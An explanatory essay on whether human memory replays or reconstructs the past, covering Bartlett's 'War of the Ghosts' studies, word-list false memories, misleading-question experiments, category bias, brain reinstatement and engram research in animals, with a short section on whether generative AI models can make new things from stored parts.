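# Replay and reconstruction in memory, and whether generative models can make something new from stored parts

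## What does it mean to say that memory replays or reconstructs the past?

People who study memory disagree about what a person does when she remembers an event. According to the long-standing recording view, also called the replay, reproductive or archival view, the brain keeps a record of the experience and remembering plays it back. The rival view is that the person reconstructs the event when she recalls it, building a representation from partial remains of the experience, general knowledge and whatever prompted her to think of it. The dispute now bears on image generators and language models too, because they produce output from material they took in earlier.

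Suppose a woman remembers a birthday party from ten years ago. She recalls a lopsided chocolate cake, a table pushed against the window, and the guests singing before the child blew out the candles. On the recording view, she experienced all of this that afternoon, all of it left a mark in her brain, and she can recall it now because the mark has lasted. Whatever she can't recall has either faded or become hard to reach. On the reconstruction view, the odd cake may well have left its own mark, but the singing didn't need to. She knows that guests sing at birthday parties, and that knowledge could put singing into her memory even if she kept no trace of it from this party. She would probably be right, since guests nearly always sing, but she might "remember" the singing even if nobody had sung at this party.

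### Basic terms

Psychologists usually divide memory into three stages. In the standard definitions, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, encoding turns incoming information into a form the brain can keep, storage maintains it over time, and retrieval gets it back. The stages overlap. Encoding is also selective, because expectations and goals shape what a person takes in, as Tarder-Stoll, Sekeres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Episodic Memory*. So even a perfectly kept record of the party would be a record of what the woman noticed and thought was happening.

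Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, and it usually comes with a sense of reliving them. Semantic memory is memory for general facts, such as Budapest being the capital of Hungary. A memory can concern one's own past and still be semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents told him about it later, and who has no sense of reliving the visit.

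People can remember an event at several levels of detail, which Tarder-Stoll and colleagues illustrate with a birthday party. Detailed memory includes what everyone wore, how the cake tasted and where people were in the room. Gist is a summary of this one party without the incidental detail. A schema is general knowledge of how such parties usually go, such as that there are cake and balloons and that only the birthday child blows out the candles. A further level is the semantic fact that a birthday party celebrates someone's date of birth. Tarder-Stoll and colleagues propose that the brain forms the detailed, gist and schematic versions together, at encoding, and that the strongest version dominates at retrieval. When the detailed version dominates, the person reproduces the event, meaning that their recall closely matches the details of the original experience or the brain activity that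 went with it. When gist or schema dominates, the person reconstructs the event.

Explanations of memory often refer to two parts of the brain, the neocortex and the hippocampus. The neocortex is the folded outer layer, whose functions include sight, hearing, language and general knowledge. The hippocampus is a small curved structure deep inside each temporal lobe. Its importance for memory became clear after surgeons removed much of it on both sides in a patient known as H.M., who could then form almost no new memories of events. Most neuroscientists now think that the hippocampus ties together the cells, scattered across the neocortex and elsewhere, that were active together during an event. The lasting physical change is called the trace, or engram. Later, a fragment of the event, such as the smell of candle smoke, can bring back the whole pattern of activity, a process called pattern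 completion.

As a memory ages, it also comes to depend more on the neocortex, through a slow reorganisation called consolidation. On the standard account, it eventually stops depending on the hippocampus altogether, but Tarder-Stoll and colleagues argue that the hippocampus stays involved for as long as a person can still retrieve the memory's details.

### Four questions in one dispute

People who argue about replay and reconstruction are often debating four questions at once, and answering one may not settle the others.

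The brain might store a separate trace for each event, with its own explicit content, like a file. Or each experience might only adjust the strengths of connections in a network that also holds many other experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the local and distributed conceptions, respectively, and reports that the distributed one has gradually become dominant. Under either conception, a trace is different from the memory a person is having, as Rugg and Renoult (2025) insist in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*. A trace is a dormant change in the brain that allows a cue to produce certain activity later, and they doubt that it makes sense to speak of a dormant memory at the level of the mind. The two are easy to confuse, and Rugg and Renoult criticize an earlier sentence in which one of them repeatedly used the word "representation" for both.

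At recall, a cue reactivates a trace. On a strict recording view, nothing else happens. Rugg and Renoult instead describe recall as combining information from the trace with general knowledge and information from the present situation. This could be so even if the trace were very rich. Recall can also change what is stored, because the brain may encode a memory again after retrieving it. The trace of the party that the woman draws on today might therefore date from last Christmas, when she told the story to her sister.

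A reconstructed memory can be accurate. General knowledge is mostly true, so filling gaps with it will mostly give true results, and Tarder-Stoll and colleagues cite evidence that prior knowledge raises accuracy overall across many experiences. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, collected a string of textbook passages that go almost directly from "reconstructive" to "unreliable", but the second doesn't follow from the first. Storage doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the woman may have stored the detail of the lopsided cake perfectly and attached it to the wrong child's party.

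The last question is whether a memory must derive from the event itself. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that it must. Their causal theory requires a trace that sustains the connection between the original experience and the later representation of it. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, describe the theory as dominating the field. In one of Martin and Deutscher's cases, a man lives through an event, describes it to a friend and then forgets it completely. The friend tells him the story. He forgets being told, and some time afterwards he seems to remember the event. His picture may be right in every detail, but his original experience caused it only through the friend, so Martin and Deutscher denied that he remembers. Rugg and Renoult agree with them, but allow that a genuine memory can also contain other material. Some philosophers reject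 the causal requirement outright. Experiments alone probably can't settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what should count as remembering.

Much of the opposition between the two views disappears once we separate these questions. Philosophers call the general positions preservationism and generationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moderate versions may be compatible, because a moderate preservationist can accept that people construct memories, and a moderate generationist needs stored material for them to construct with. The extreme versions do conflict. Some preservationists hold that a genuine memory can add nothing to the content of the original experience, while some generationists hold that it need not include any of that content.

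### From the wax tablet to the laboratory

Defenders of the recording view have usually compared memory to a way of storing things. Plato offered two such comparisons in *Theaetetus* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library). In the first, Socrates asks his listener to imagine a block of wax in the soul. We hold the wax under our perceptions and thoughts, which leave imprints as a seal ring does, and we remember for as long as the imprint lasts. People with soft wax learn and forget quickly, while people with hard wax do both slowly. Socrates also uses the wax to explain error. A man who knows two people sees them both indistinctly from far off and fits the imprint of one to the sight of the other, like someone putting a shoe on the wrong foot. He makes the mistake in matching sound imprints to what he sees, so finding that people misremember does not by itself refute a recording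 view. Later in the dialogue, Socrates replaces the wax with an aviary, in which pieces of knowledge are birds that a person has caught and penned.

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, first published in 1690, Locke called memory the "Store-house of our Ideas", but within a few lines he withdrew most of that image. He argued that an idea exists only while someone perceives it, so the ideas in our memories are "actually no where". The mind has an ability to revive them, and "as it were paint them anew on it self". Still, Locke took the revived perception to be one that the mind had had before.

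Richard Semon, a German biologist, introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the "enduring though primarily latent modifications in the irritable substance" that a stimulus produces. The storage metaphor inspired him, but his definition doesn't specify what the modification contains. Researchers can now locate engram cells in rodents and reactivate them artificially. This is good evidence that events leave lasting physical changes, but it doesn't show whether those changes are copies of the events.

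Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced experiments to the study of memory in 1885. He wrote of experiences as "inscribed" in the mind and of traces that remembering "read off", and his method fitted this metaphor. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, chosen to avoid the complication of meaning, and measured the time or number of repetitions he needed. A schema can contribute almost nothing to recalling such lists, so the experimenter can measure only how well the learner reproduces them.

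Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, took nearly the opposite approach. In the experiments behind his book *Remembering* (1932), he had people read stories from unfamiliar cultures, most famously the Native American tale *The War of the Ghosts*, and write them out from memory. In some experiments he gave one person's version to the next person to learn. The stories changed, and Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction". But as Ost and Costall document, he had picked such stories partly because he expected them to change a good deal as they were passed on, and he conceded that the experimental conditions encouraged people to shorten them.

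Ebbinghaus and Bartlett each used a task that suited his theory. Ebbinghaus took away the knowledge that people use to reconstruct, while Bartlett chose material that his readers' own knowledge would distort. Bartlett was also less extreme than his reputation. In 1968 he wrote that he had never said that literal retrieval was impossible, only that it "requires special constricting conditions". Wagoner also argues in *The Constructive Mind* that construction, for Bartlett, worked together with retention of the past and was never invention out of nothing.

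### Generative models and latent variables

Bartlett had no detailed mechanism to offer for reconstruction. Generative models, which come from machine learning, are now the leading candidate for one.

A child sees bananas from the side, from above, in a bowl and half peeled. Each view puts a different pattern of light on her eye. She learns that one kind of object produces all these patterns, rather than memorising each one, and that its appearance varies with factors such as angle, distance and ripeness. These factors are called latent variables because she never observes them directly and has to infer them from what she sees. Once she has learned them, she can also use them to picture a banana she has never seen, such as a green one standing on end on a piano.

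A generative model is a system that learns the structure of its data in this sense and can produce new examples of the same kind. Write *x* for an observation, such as an image, and *z* for a setting of the latent variables. The model assigns a probability *p(z)* to each setting, and a probability *p(x | z)* to each image given that setting. Together these determine how probable any image is:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

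To get the probability of an image *x*, we multiply the probability of each possible setting *z* by the probability that *z* would yield *x*, then add up the results. Recognising a banana means inferring a likely *z* from *x*, while picturing one means choosing a *z* and producing an *x* from it.

With such a system, the brain might keep only the latent variables of an experience, as *Optimal forgetting* (2020) proposes, and use the generative model to supply likely values for whatever it discarded. Someone would keep "ripe banana, blue plate, seen from above", lose the actual speckles on the skin, and recall plausible speckles instead. Schemas fit this account too. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) treats a schema as a set of expectations for rebuilding a certain kind of scene, so the schema for an office predicts desks and chairs.

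### Neural replay and the recording view

The word "replay" has two meanings in this field. It is an old name for the recording view, a theory about what people do when they remember. Neuroscientists use it to mean the brief, speeded-up sequences in which cells in the hippocampus fire during rest or sleep. "Neural replay" is a clearer name for this firing.

The hippocampus replays the day's experiences at night, but this does not confirm the recording view of memory. Much neural replay happens when nobody is trying to remember anything, and the sequences often match nothing that the animal did. Even perfectly faithful replay would be compatible with reconstruction, because a brain could use it to train a system that reconstructs. In Spens and Burgess's model, for example, a network representing the hippocampus stores events and replays them, and a second network representing the neocortex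 learns from these replays how to generate scenes. After consolidation, the model recalls events by generating them. *GENESIS* (2025), another computational model of memory, also links neural replay to the training of generative models in the brain.

Brain activity during recall bears more directly on the recording view. When people remember something, the pattern of activity in the neocortex partly matches the pattern from the original experience, which researchers call reinstatement. How closely the patterns match, and what makes up the rest of the activity during recall, are empirical questions.

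### The question about machines

Image generators and language models are very large generative models. They train on huge collections of pictures or text and then produce pictures or text. If such a model has only what it took from its training data, can its output be new?

The green banana on the piano suggests that something new can be made from stored parts. The child had never seen that picture, although she had come across everything in it before. She had learned from experience a set of factors that can vary independently, and these have far more possible combinations than she has had experiences. *GENESIS* includes a small computational version of this process, in which the model builds an item by combining features from three different stored items. The objection that whatever comes out must already have gone in would be much stronger against a model that had merely kept its training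 items. Researchers can measure how far real models do that.

Some memory researchers study memory and generative models together. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, use a language model to represent the neocortex. Their simulated hippocampus stores the gist of an episode and the details that the gist doesn't predict, and the language model rebuilds the episode from these. Recall and generation have different standards of success, though, since a witness who adds something new to her account has made a mistake, while a user who asks an image generator for a new picture does not want a copy of a training picture.

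In 1923, Bartlett was sceptical that people could make something new from stored parts. He wrote that a member of a social group may "make new patterns of the old material", but "in the actual invention of new detail he is practically helpless". He made one exception, for people with access to communities that have a different culture.

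## What do errors of memory show?

If memory worked like a recording, it could fade or lose parts, but it shouldn't gain details that the original lacked. Psychologists who think memories are reconstructed have therefore relied heavily on errors as evidence, especially errors that fit what a person already knew or heard about later. How strongly these errors count against the recording view depends on what causes them, and psychologists still dispute the causes.

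### "The War of the Ghosts"

In the story Bartlett made famous, two young men go to the river to hunt seals and meet five men in a canoe, who want them to join a raid. One of the young men goes. During the fighting, a warrior says the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

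Bartlett's readers in Cambridge read the story twice at normal speed and wrote it out about fifteen minutes later, then again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Wagoner (2015) reports in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that the biggest changes came in the first version, and later versions kept its form while losing more detail. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second version over half the readers had changed the canoes to boats. Readers tended to drop whatever puzzled them or find a reason for it. One decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and another turned the black thing into the man's soul. Only one reader in twenty remembered the proper names, and that reader still knew them ten years later.

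Bartlett printed his readers' whole versions of the story and commented on them, with almost no statistics. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson raised a serious doubt about his conclusions, which was that he hadn't pressed his readers to be accurate, so some of them may have knowingly invented material to fill gaps. When Gauld and Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, they found few errors. But as Wagoner points out, their participants wrote the story down immediately after hearing it, and they didn't count omissions or swaps such as "boats" for "canoes" as errors.

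Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed the original procedure more closely. They tested people after 15 minutes, after a week, and, if they could still reach them, after six months. Some people had strict instructions and others had lenient ones. The instructions seemed to matter at the first test but made no difference a week later. In both groups, people remembered less as time passed, and a growing share of what they remembered was distorted. At the long delays, people also added statements that weren't in the story.

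Bergman and Roediger thought that nobody had managed to replicate Bartlett's experiments before, although Wagoner lists several earlier replications that memory researchers had forgotten. Bartlett found that recall declined over repeated tests, but other experimenters had found that people recalled more on each successive test. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced this conflict mainly to timing. Recall tends to improve when tests are close together and decline when they are far apart.

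### Words missing from the list

In 1959 James Deese read people lists such as *thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt, injection*. When they recalled this list, they often included *needle*, which wasn't on it. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995, and psychologists now call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. In their two experiments people recalled the unlisted word 40% and 55% of the time.

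On an immediate test, people recall the missing word about as often as words from the middle of the list, according to Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011). After a delay, they may recall it more often than the words they heard, because they forget those words faster.

DRM experiments often use a recognition test, in which people see a word and say whether it was on the list. Suppose people say yes whenever a word feels familiar enough. They might say yes to *needle* more often than to an unrelated word because *needle* feels more familiar, which would be a false memory. Or they might have worked out the theme of the list and lowered their threshold for any word that fits. Miller and Wolford (1999) argued for the lower threshold in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*. Wixted and Stretch (2000) replied in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory* that the same data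 fit a false-memory account equally well. Raising the familiarity and lowering the threshold by the same amount produce the same number of yeses, so counting yeses can't show which happened.

*The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions* reports that people with amnesia from brain damage falsely recognise fewer of the missing words than healthy people do. They still know that thread and pins go with needles, so this knowledge alone can't produce the error, and a person also has to retain something from the list.

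The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, may control how much general knowledge gets into a memory. In *False recall is reduced by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Warren, Jones and Duff (2014) gave the DRM task to seven patients with damage there and fourteen healthy people. The patients recalled significantly fewer of the missing words, but their false recognition was only marginally lower. This fits the evidence that Tarder-Stoll and colleagues review, in which damage to the medial prefrontal cortex affects schematic memory while damage to the hippocampus affects detailed recollection.

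However, seven patients is a small group, and other evidence points the other way. In another DRM experiment, patients with frontal damage but no amnesia produced more false memories than healthy people. Ventromedial damage can also lead to confabulation, in which patients describe events that never happened and believe what they say. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, mentions patients who acted on such beliefs, for instance by taking a train to a job they had held when they were young. Perhaps the region both applies schemas during recall and helps to check the result, so that different injuries have opposite effects. Warren and colleagues' result supports the first role, but I wouldn't put much weight on it without a larger study.

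### Misleading questions

Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues tested whether information that arrives after an event can change what people remember of it. In five experiments and a pilot study, published in 1978, they showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. In the best-known version, the car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign, and a later question mentioned one sign or the other. People then chose which of two slides they had seen. 75% chose correctly when the question had mentioned the right sign, compared with 41% when it had mentioned the wrong one. Misleading information reduced accuracy more when it came just before the final test than when it came straight after the slides.

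Loftus took such results to show that people integrate the later information into their memory of the event. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that accuracy could fall without any change to the original memory. Suppose that half the people remember the sign and half don't. If nobody misleads them, the second half guess, and half of those guesses are right, so 75% of all answers are correct. If a question has mentioned the wrong sign, the people who remember still choose correctly, but the rest choose the sign from the question, so accuracy drops to 50%.

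McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore replaced the suggested item in the final choice with a new one. People who had forgotten the original now had to guess, whether or not they had been misled. Misled people did about as well as the others, which suggests that the original memory had survived. In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) changed the test again, asking for a yes or no to each item so that people could accept both the original and the suggestion. Both sides accepted that misleading questions change what people report, but they disagreed about what happens to the memory trace.

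### Colours, locations and a weighted average

It is hard to say how much general knowledge should contribute to a person's memory of a story or word list, but easier with simpler tasks. In 1991 Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Susan Duncan showed people a dot in a circle, removed the dot and asked them to mark where it had been. People tended to place it too close to the middle of its quadrant, as if they had divided the circle with a vertical and a horizontal line. People make a similar mistake with colours, remembering a shade as closer to a typical blue or green than it was.

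This bias can make memory more accurate. Suppose that shades are numbered on a scale, and that the blues a woman has seen have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. She sees a blue, and her trace of it has the value 40, but the trace is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 10. Her best estimate of the shade is then a little above 40. Blues near 60 are more common than blues near 20, so a trace of 40 is more likely to have come from a shade slightly above 40 than from one slightly below.

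Write *m* for the trace, *μ* for the category's mean, and *σ<sub>m</sub>* and *σ<sub>c</sub>* for the standard deviations of the trace and the category. If both follow a bell curve, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here *w* is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, so the best answer is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. If the trace fades until its standard deviation is 20, *w* falls to 0.5 and the best answer becomes 50.

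In the second case, always reporting the trace would give an expected squared error of 20², or 400. Always answering 60 would also give 400, because that is the category's variance. Averaging the trace with 60 halves each error, which divides its square by four. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error is 400/4 + 400/4 = 200, half of what she would get from the trace alone.

This makes her more accurate on average across many shades, but not for every shade. If the true value is an unusual 20, her answers will centre on 40, and her expected squared error will be 500 instead of 400.

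The evidence that people follow this rule is mixed. In 2010 Sean Duffy, Huttenlocher and colleagues reported that people's estimates of the lengths of lines leaned towards the average of all the lines they had seen so far, as the model predicts. Duffy and John Smith reanalysed the data in 2018 and concluded that they didn't fit the model. They found that recent lines influenced people's answers, and in several of their analyses the overall average had no significant effect.

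### From errors to reconstruction

The argument from error runs roughly as follows:

1. People sincerely remember details that an event did not contain.
2. These details tend to fit their general knowledge or information they met later.
3. Playing back a record of the event, however faded, could not supply such details.
4. So something besides a record of the event contributes to these memories.
5. Accurate memories come from the same process as mistaken ones.
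6. So remembering in general is reconstructive.

A defender of the recording view can deny the first premise and say that people have a faithful but faded record and guess at the rest. Bergman and Roediger's results count against deliberate guessing, since strict instructions didn't help after a week. Results from word lists do too. According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026), people accept the missing words even when experimenters tell them not to, and often report vivid, confident memories of them. People might still be guessing without realising it. But if an unnoticed guess becomes part of what a person seems to remember, the defender has conceded most of what the reconstruction view claims.

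Category bias allows a more exact test. Suppose the true shade is 40 and the trace has a standard deviation of 20. Someone who reports her trace half the time and guesses 60 the other half will give a mean answer of 50, and so will someone who always averages her trace equally with 60. The spread of their answers distinguishes them, because the standard deviation is about 17 for the guesser and 10 for the averager. Guessing also doesn't improve accuracy over many shades, since the expected squared error stays at 400. Even a clear result in favour of averaging wouldn't show whether the category affected the trace when it formed or only the answer at recall.

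Another reply is that people replay an accurate record but mistake its source. Someone who hears *thread*, *pin* and *thimble* may think of *needle*, which is not on the list, and later mistake the thought for a word they heard. Beato and Arndt (2021) found support for this in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*. False recognition rose with how strongly the list words brought the missing word to mind, but not with how strongly the missing word brought the list words to mind. Misled witnesses could likewise remember the question accurately but wrongly believe that they saw its contents in the slides. So neither the DRM effect nor the misinformation effect shows that the stored records are inaccurate.

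This reply is a better defense of the view that memory stores events accurately than of the view that remembering plays them back. A witness who remembers the car from the slides and the sign from the question in one scene has combined two records into a scene she never experienced.

Some additions to stories are harder to explain as confusion about the source of a memory. When Wagoner and Gillespie (2014) had pairs of people recall "The War of the Ghosts" together, several participants added that the hero was a ghost. The original story doesn't directly suggest this, and the addition doesn't appear in Bartlett's data. Wagoner suspects that the participants were using a plot they knew from films such as *The Sixth Sense*. They could have borrowed the general plot, which is how a schema is supposed to work, without mistaking a scene in the film for a scene in the story.

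But they may have misread the story that way from the start and remembered their reading accurately. Over six sessions, Kay (1955) read people the original again after each attempt to reproduce it, and their versions still stayed close to their first one. Kay concluded that construction happens mainly during the initial perception and first reproduction. The growing share of distorted material in Bergman and Roediger's experiment doesn't refute this, because people might forget the accurate parts faster. The new statements that people added after long delays are better evidence that construction continues after the first reading, since forgetting alone can't add anything.

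The fifth premise needs separate support, because experiments designed to produce errors can't show how people arrive at accurate memories, or how often they do. The weighted average does show how one process could produce both accurate and mistaken memories. As the trace becomes more precise, *w* approaches 1 and the answer approaches the trace, so a precise trace yields near-perfect reproduction. Memories in Spens and Burgess's far more complex model also drift towards expectations.

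Wagoner and Gillespie's pairs sometimes reached the right answer by construction too. One man remembered two people hunting. His partner objected that they were looking for seals. The first man then combined the two suggestions and said they were hunting seals, as in the original story.

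## How accurate is ordinary recall?

Researchers usually can't measure how accurately people recall an ordinary day because they have no record to check the answers against. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) avoided this problem by testing people on real events whose details the researchers already knew.

### A gallery tour and a mask fitting

Researchers tested how accurately people remembered two events. One was an audio-guided art tour that the researchers designed for the experiment. The other was a respirator-mask fitting that all employees at a hospital had to attend, according to *How accurate is our memory?*, an account of the study for general readers. Younger and older adults described these events in as much detail as they could, after delays of two days to two years. Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* reports that 74 people took part, and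 that those who went on the tour described it two days later. The researchers broke each description into separate details, such as actions, colours and positions, and checked every detail they could against what had happened.

Between 93% and 95% of these details were correct, whatever the person's age and however long the delay. The number of details people recalled fell with age and delay. Even at best, people recalled only about 25% of their experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Diamond and colleagues also surveyed memory scientists and other academics, who guessed that people would be much less accurate than this.

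A memory can be very incomplete but very accurate, because completeness is the share of details a person correctly reports, while accuracy is the share of their statements that are true. Suppose the tour contained 400 details that a researcher could check, and a woman reports 100 of them correctly and adds 6 that are wrong. Her recall is 25% complete (100 of 400) and 94% accurate (100 of 106). Forgetting more of the tour would make her recall less complete, but it would make it less accurate only if she filled the gaps with mistakes. In free recall, she can instead stop talking, or say that a painting showed a harbour without saying how many boats were in it. People's judgement about what to leave out may therefore partly explain the high accuracy.

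These results don't conflict with the high rates of false recall for word lists. Suppose someone recalls eight words from each list, and also recalls the missing word half the time. On average she gives 8 right words and 0.5 wrong ones per list, so 94% of the words she recalls are correct. The 50% false-recall rate applies only to the missing word, which the experimenter picked because people were likely to add it.

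Diamond notes that the study tested memory under fairly "clean" conditions, with no misinformation, leading questions or easily confused events. A witness to a crime may face all three. People who remember separate details accurately may also still put them together incorrectly. Baycrest, the research centre where Levine works, describes a related study in which older adults tended to do worse than younger ones at remembering the order of events.

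The study is strong evidence that reconstruction need not make memory unreliable, but weaker evidence that people reproduce what they experienced. Someone who knows about galleries could correctly say there were labels beside the paintings without remembering any labels. General knowledge helps much less in saying what a particular painting showed.

### Brain activity during recall

Researchers can also look for reproduction with brain scans, which can reveal neural reinstatement, a match between brain activity during recall and during the original event.

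Researchers often measure it with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. Write *E<sub>i</sub>* for the pattern across one region while a person looks at picture *i*, and *R<sub>i</sub>* for the pattern while she later recalls it. With *n* pictures and *r* for correlation, a simple measure of reinstatement is:

$$S_i = r(E_i, R_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(E_i, R_j)$$

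The first term is the correlation between the brain patterns for seeing a picture and recalling it. The second is the average correlation between seeing that picture and recalling each of the others. Researchers subtract it because patterns from one brain tend to resemble each other whatever the person is recalling. If the correlation is 0.15 for the same picture and averages 0.10 for the others, *S<sub>i</sub>* is 0.05. This would show that something about the picture came back, but not that the whole experience did. If it was the only picture of a beach, the general idea of a beach could produce this result, so a stricter test would compare it with other pictures of beaches.

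Tarder-Stoll and colleagues review experiments that found reinstatement in the hippocampus, in frontal and parietal cortex, and in early visual areas, and it tends to be greater when recall succeeds. In one study, people's recognition of visual details in pictures was correlated with the return of simple visual features in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process what the eyes see. This is some of the best evidence for reproduction, because general knowledge is unlikely to supply such specific features. But people with severely deficient autobiographical memory, a lifelong condition in which they barely relive past events, relied more on the meaning of the pictures. They usually manage well in everyday life, so people may be able to reach similar answers in different ways.

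Brain activity during recall also differs systematically from activity during the original experience. Information about an object tends to be stronger in visual areas when a person sees it and in parietal cortex when she recalls it. Parietal patterns during recall reflect both her general knowledge of such objects and her memory of this one, and they predict distortions in her memory.

Recalling a picture also differs from seeing it in timing. In an experiment that Tarder-Stoll and colleagues describe, people learned to associate words with photographs or line drawings of living and non-living things. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When people looked at a picture, the signal that distinguished photographs from drawings peaked before the signal that distinguished living from non-living things. When they recalled the picture, the order was reversed. We would expect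 this if people begin with the meaning of a picture and then rebuild its appearance. However, they could also use the meaning to find an intact record of the picture.

Reinstatement doesn't guarantee remembering. Griffiths (2026), in *Alpha Oscillations Track the Projection of Reactivated Memories into Conscious Awareness*, analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 31 people who had learned to pair words with videos. Activity patterns for a video sometimes returned in sensory cortex without the person recalling it. Recall was more likely when those patterns pulsed in the alpha rhythm, roughly ten cycles a second, and when overall alpha activity in sensory cortex weakened. Even when reinstatement and recall occur together, scans can't show that one causes the other.

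### Switching a memory on

In mice, researchers can test directly whether particular neurons cause recall. They alter certain neurons so that any active during a chosen period start making a light-sensitive protein. During that period, they give a mouse a shock in a box, and the neurons active at the time become tagged with the protein. Later, they put the mouse in a different box and shine light into its brain through a thin fibre, making the tagged neurons fire. The mouse freezes, as mice do when they are afraid. Tarder-Stoll and colleagues cite several experiments in which stimulating tagged neurons was enough to trigger a memory, and others in which silencing them prevented a mouse from showing fear.

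Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues used this method in 2013 to create a false memory, in an experiment that Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* explains for students. They let mice explore one box and tagged hippocampal cells that were active there. Then they shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate those cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They froze much less in an unfamiliar box.

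The experiment shows that a trace can help to cause a memory of something that didn't happen, but not that the trace was inaccurate. The mice had visited the first box and had received a shock, and the researchers linked the two events. Something similar can happen without any light. In a study by Zaki and colleagues that Tarder-Stoll and colleagues review, mice that had a bad experience in one place later froze in a neutral place they had visited two days before the experience, but not in one they had visited two days after it or in a new place. The cells from the earlier visit may have fired again while the mice were resting, and so become linked to the bad experience.

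Freezing is a crude measure of memory because it shows that a mouse is afraid but not how much detail the mouse recalls. Artificial stimulation may also make memory look more like playback than it normally is. In a 2025 study by Ko and colleagues, tagged hippocampal cells at first became active again in the box where the mice had received a shock, but not in a new box. A month later, the cells became active in both boxes, and the mice feared both. New neurons seem to contribute to this change by disturbing old connections. When the researchers used radiation to prevent most new neurons from forming in the hippocampus, the tagged cells remained selective for the shock box.

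### Recovering forgotten memories

A memory can persist after an animal stops acting on it. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026) exposed fruit flies to one odour with electric shocks and then to a second odour without shocks. The flies avoided the first odour for a few hours but had stopped by the next day. The researchers then returned them to the training chamber and gave them the first odour again, without shocks, for two or three one-minute sessions. An hour later, the flies avoided it again. Flies that had never received shocks did not, so the reminder had recovered something from the training. The reminder failed when the researchers changed the chamber's lighting or texture, but it could still work a week after training.

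During forgetting, a memory trace appeared in a pair of neurons that don't normally steer flies towards or away from odours. After the reminder, another trace returned in neurons that do.

When the researchers used the harmless second odour as the reminder, the flies started avoiding that odour instead. A new odour didn't have this effect, and neither did the second odour if the flies had first smelled it in a chamber with a different texture. Yang and colleagues call the false memory an inaccurate reconstruction from stored traces, but it depended on different dopamine-releasing neurons from those that recovered the true memory. The argument from errors assumes that accurate and mistaken memories come from the same process, which may not be true in flies. However, a fly that avoids an odour may not be remembering in anything like the human sense.

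The evidence for hidden traces in people is weaker. In *Neural Traces of Forgotten Memories Persist in Humans and are Behaviorally Relevant*, researchers scanned people who had learned pairs of faces and objects. The next day, people chose the right object more often than chance even when they said they were guessing. The researchers also reported brain activity linked to correct guesses, but a reviewer objected that the main results appeared in only one of the two types of scan. The reviewer also suspected that these memories were merely weak, and that people could recognise the object but not recall it.

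### Trace transformation theory

Tarder-Stoll and colleagues explain these changes with trace transformation theory. In this theory, the brain forms detailed, gist and schematic versions of an event together, and the strongest version governs recall. They propose that the back of the hippocampus supports the details, the front supports the gist, and the medial prefrontal cortex supports the schema. Details usually dominate recall at first, but less so as they fade. However, an event that closely fits a familiar schema can be recalled in schematic form straight away, and a good reminder can bring back details much later.

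Rats, for example, freeze the day after a shock when they are in the box where it happened, and a month later they also freeze in a similar box. When researchers put rats back in the original box as a reminder after this delay, the rats froze there the next day but not in the similar one. According to the theory, the detailed version of the memory had survived, and the reminder made it dominant again. The rats might instead have relearned what the original box was like, though the hippocampus was more active when they returned to it, as the theory would predict.

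Tompary, Zhou and Davachi (2020), in *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary*, tested whether schemas gain influence because they grow stronger or because the details grow weaker. They had 57 people learn the positions of pictures on a ring. Most animals were near one point and most objects near the opposite point, so people could learn both the individual positions and the general rule. Everyone took a test immediately, then one group took another test after a day and the other group after a week.

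People placed pictures less accurately after a week, but not after a day. On every test, they were more accurate when a picture's true position was near the centre of its category. This advantage grew over the week, but not over the day, and was larger for pictures that people felt less sure about.

On the delayed tests, people also guessed where new animals and objects would go. The one-week group placed these pictures further from the category centres than the one-day group did, so the schema had weakened over time. Its influence on their memories still grew, apparently because their memories of individual positions had faded faster.

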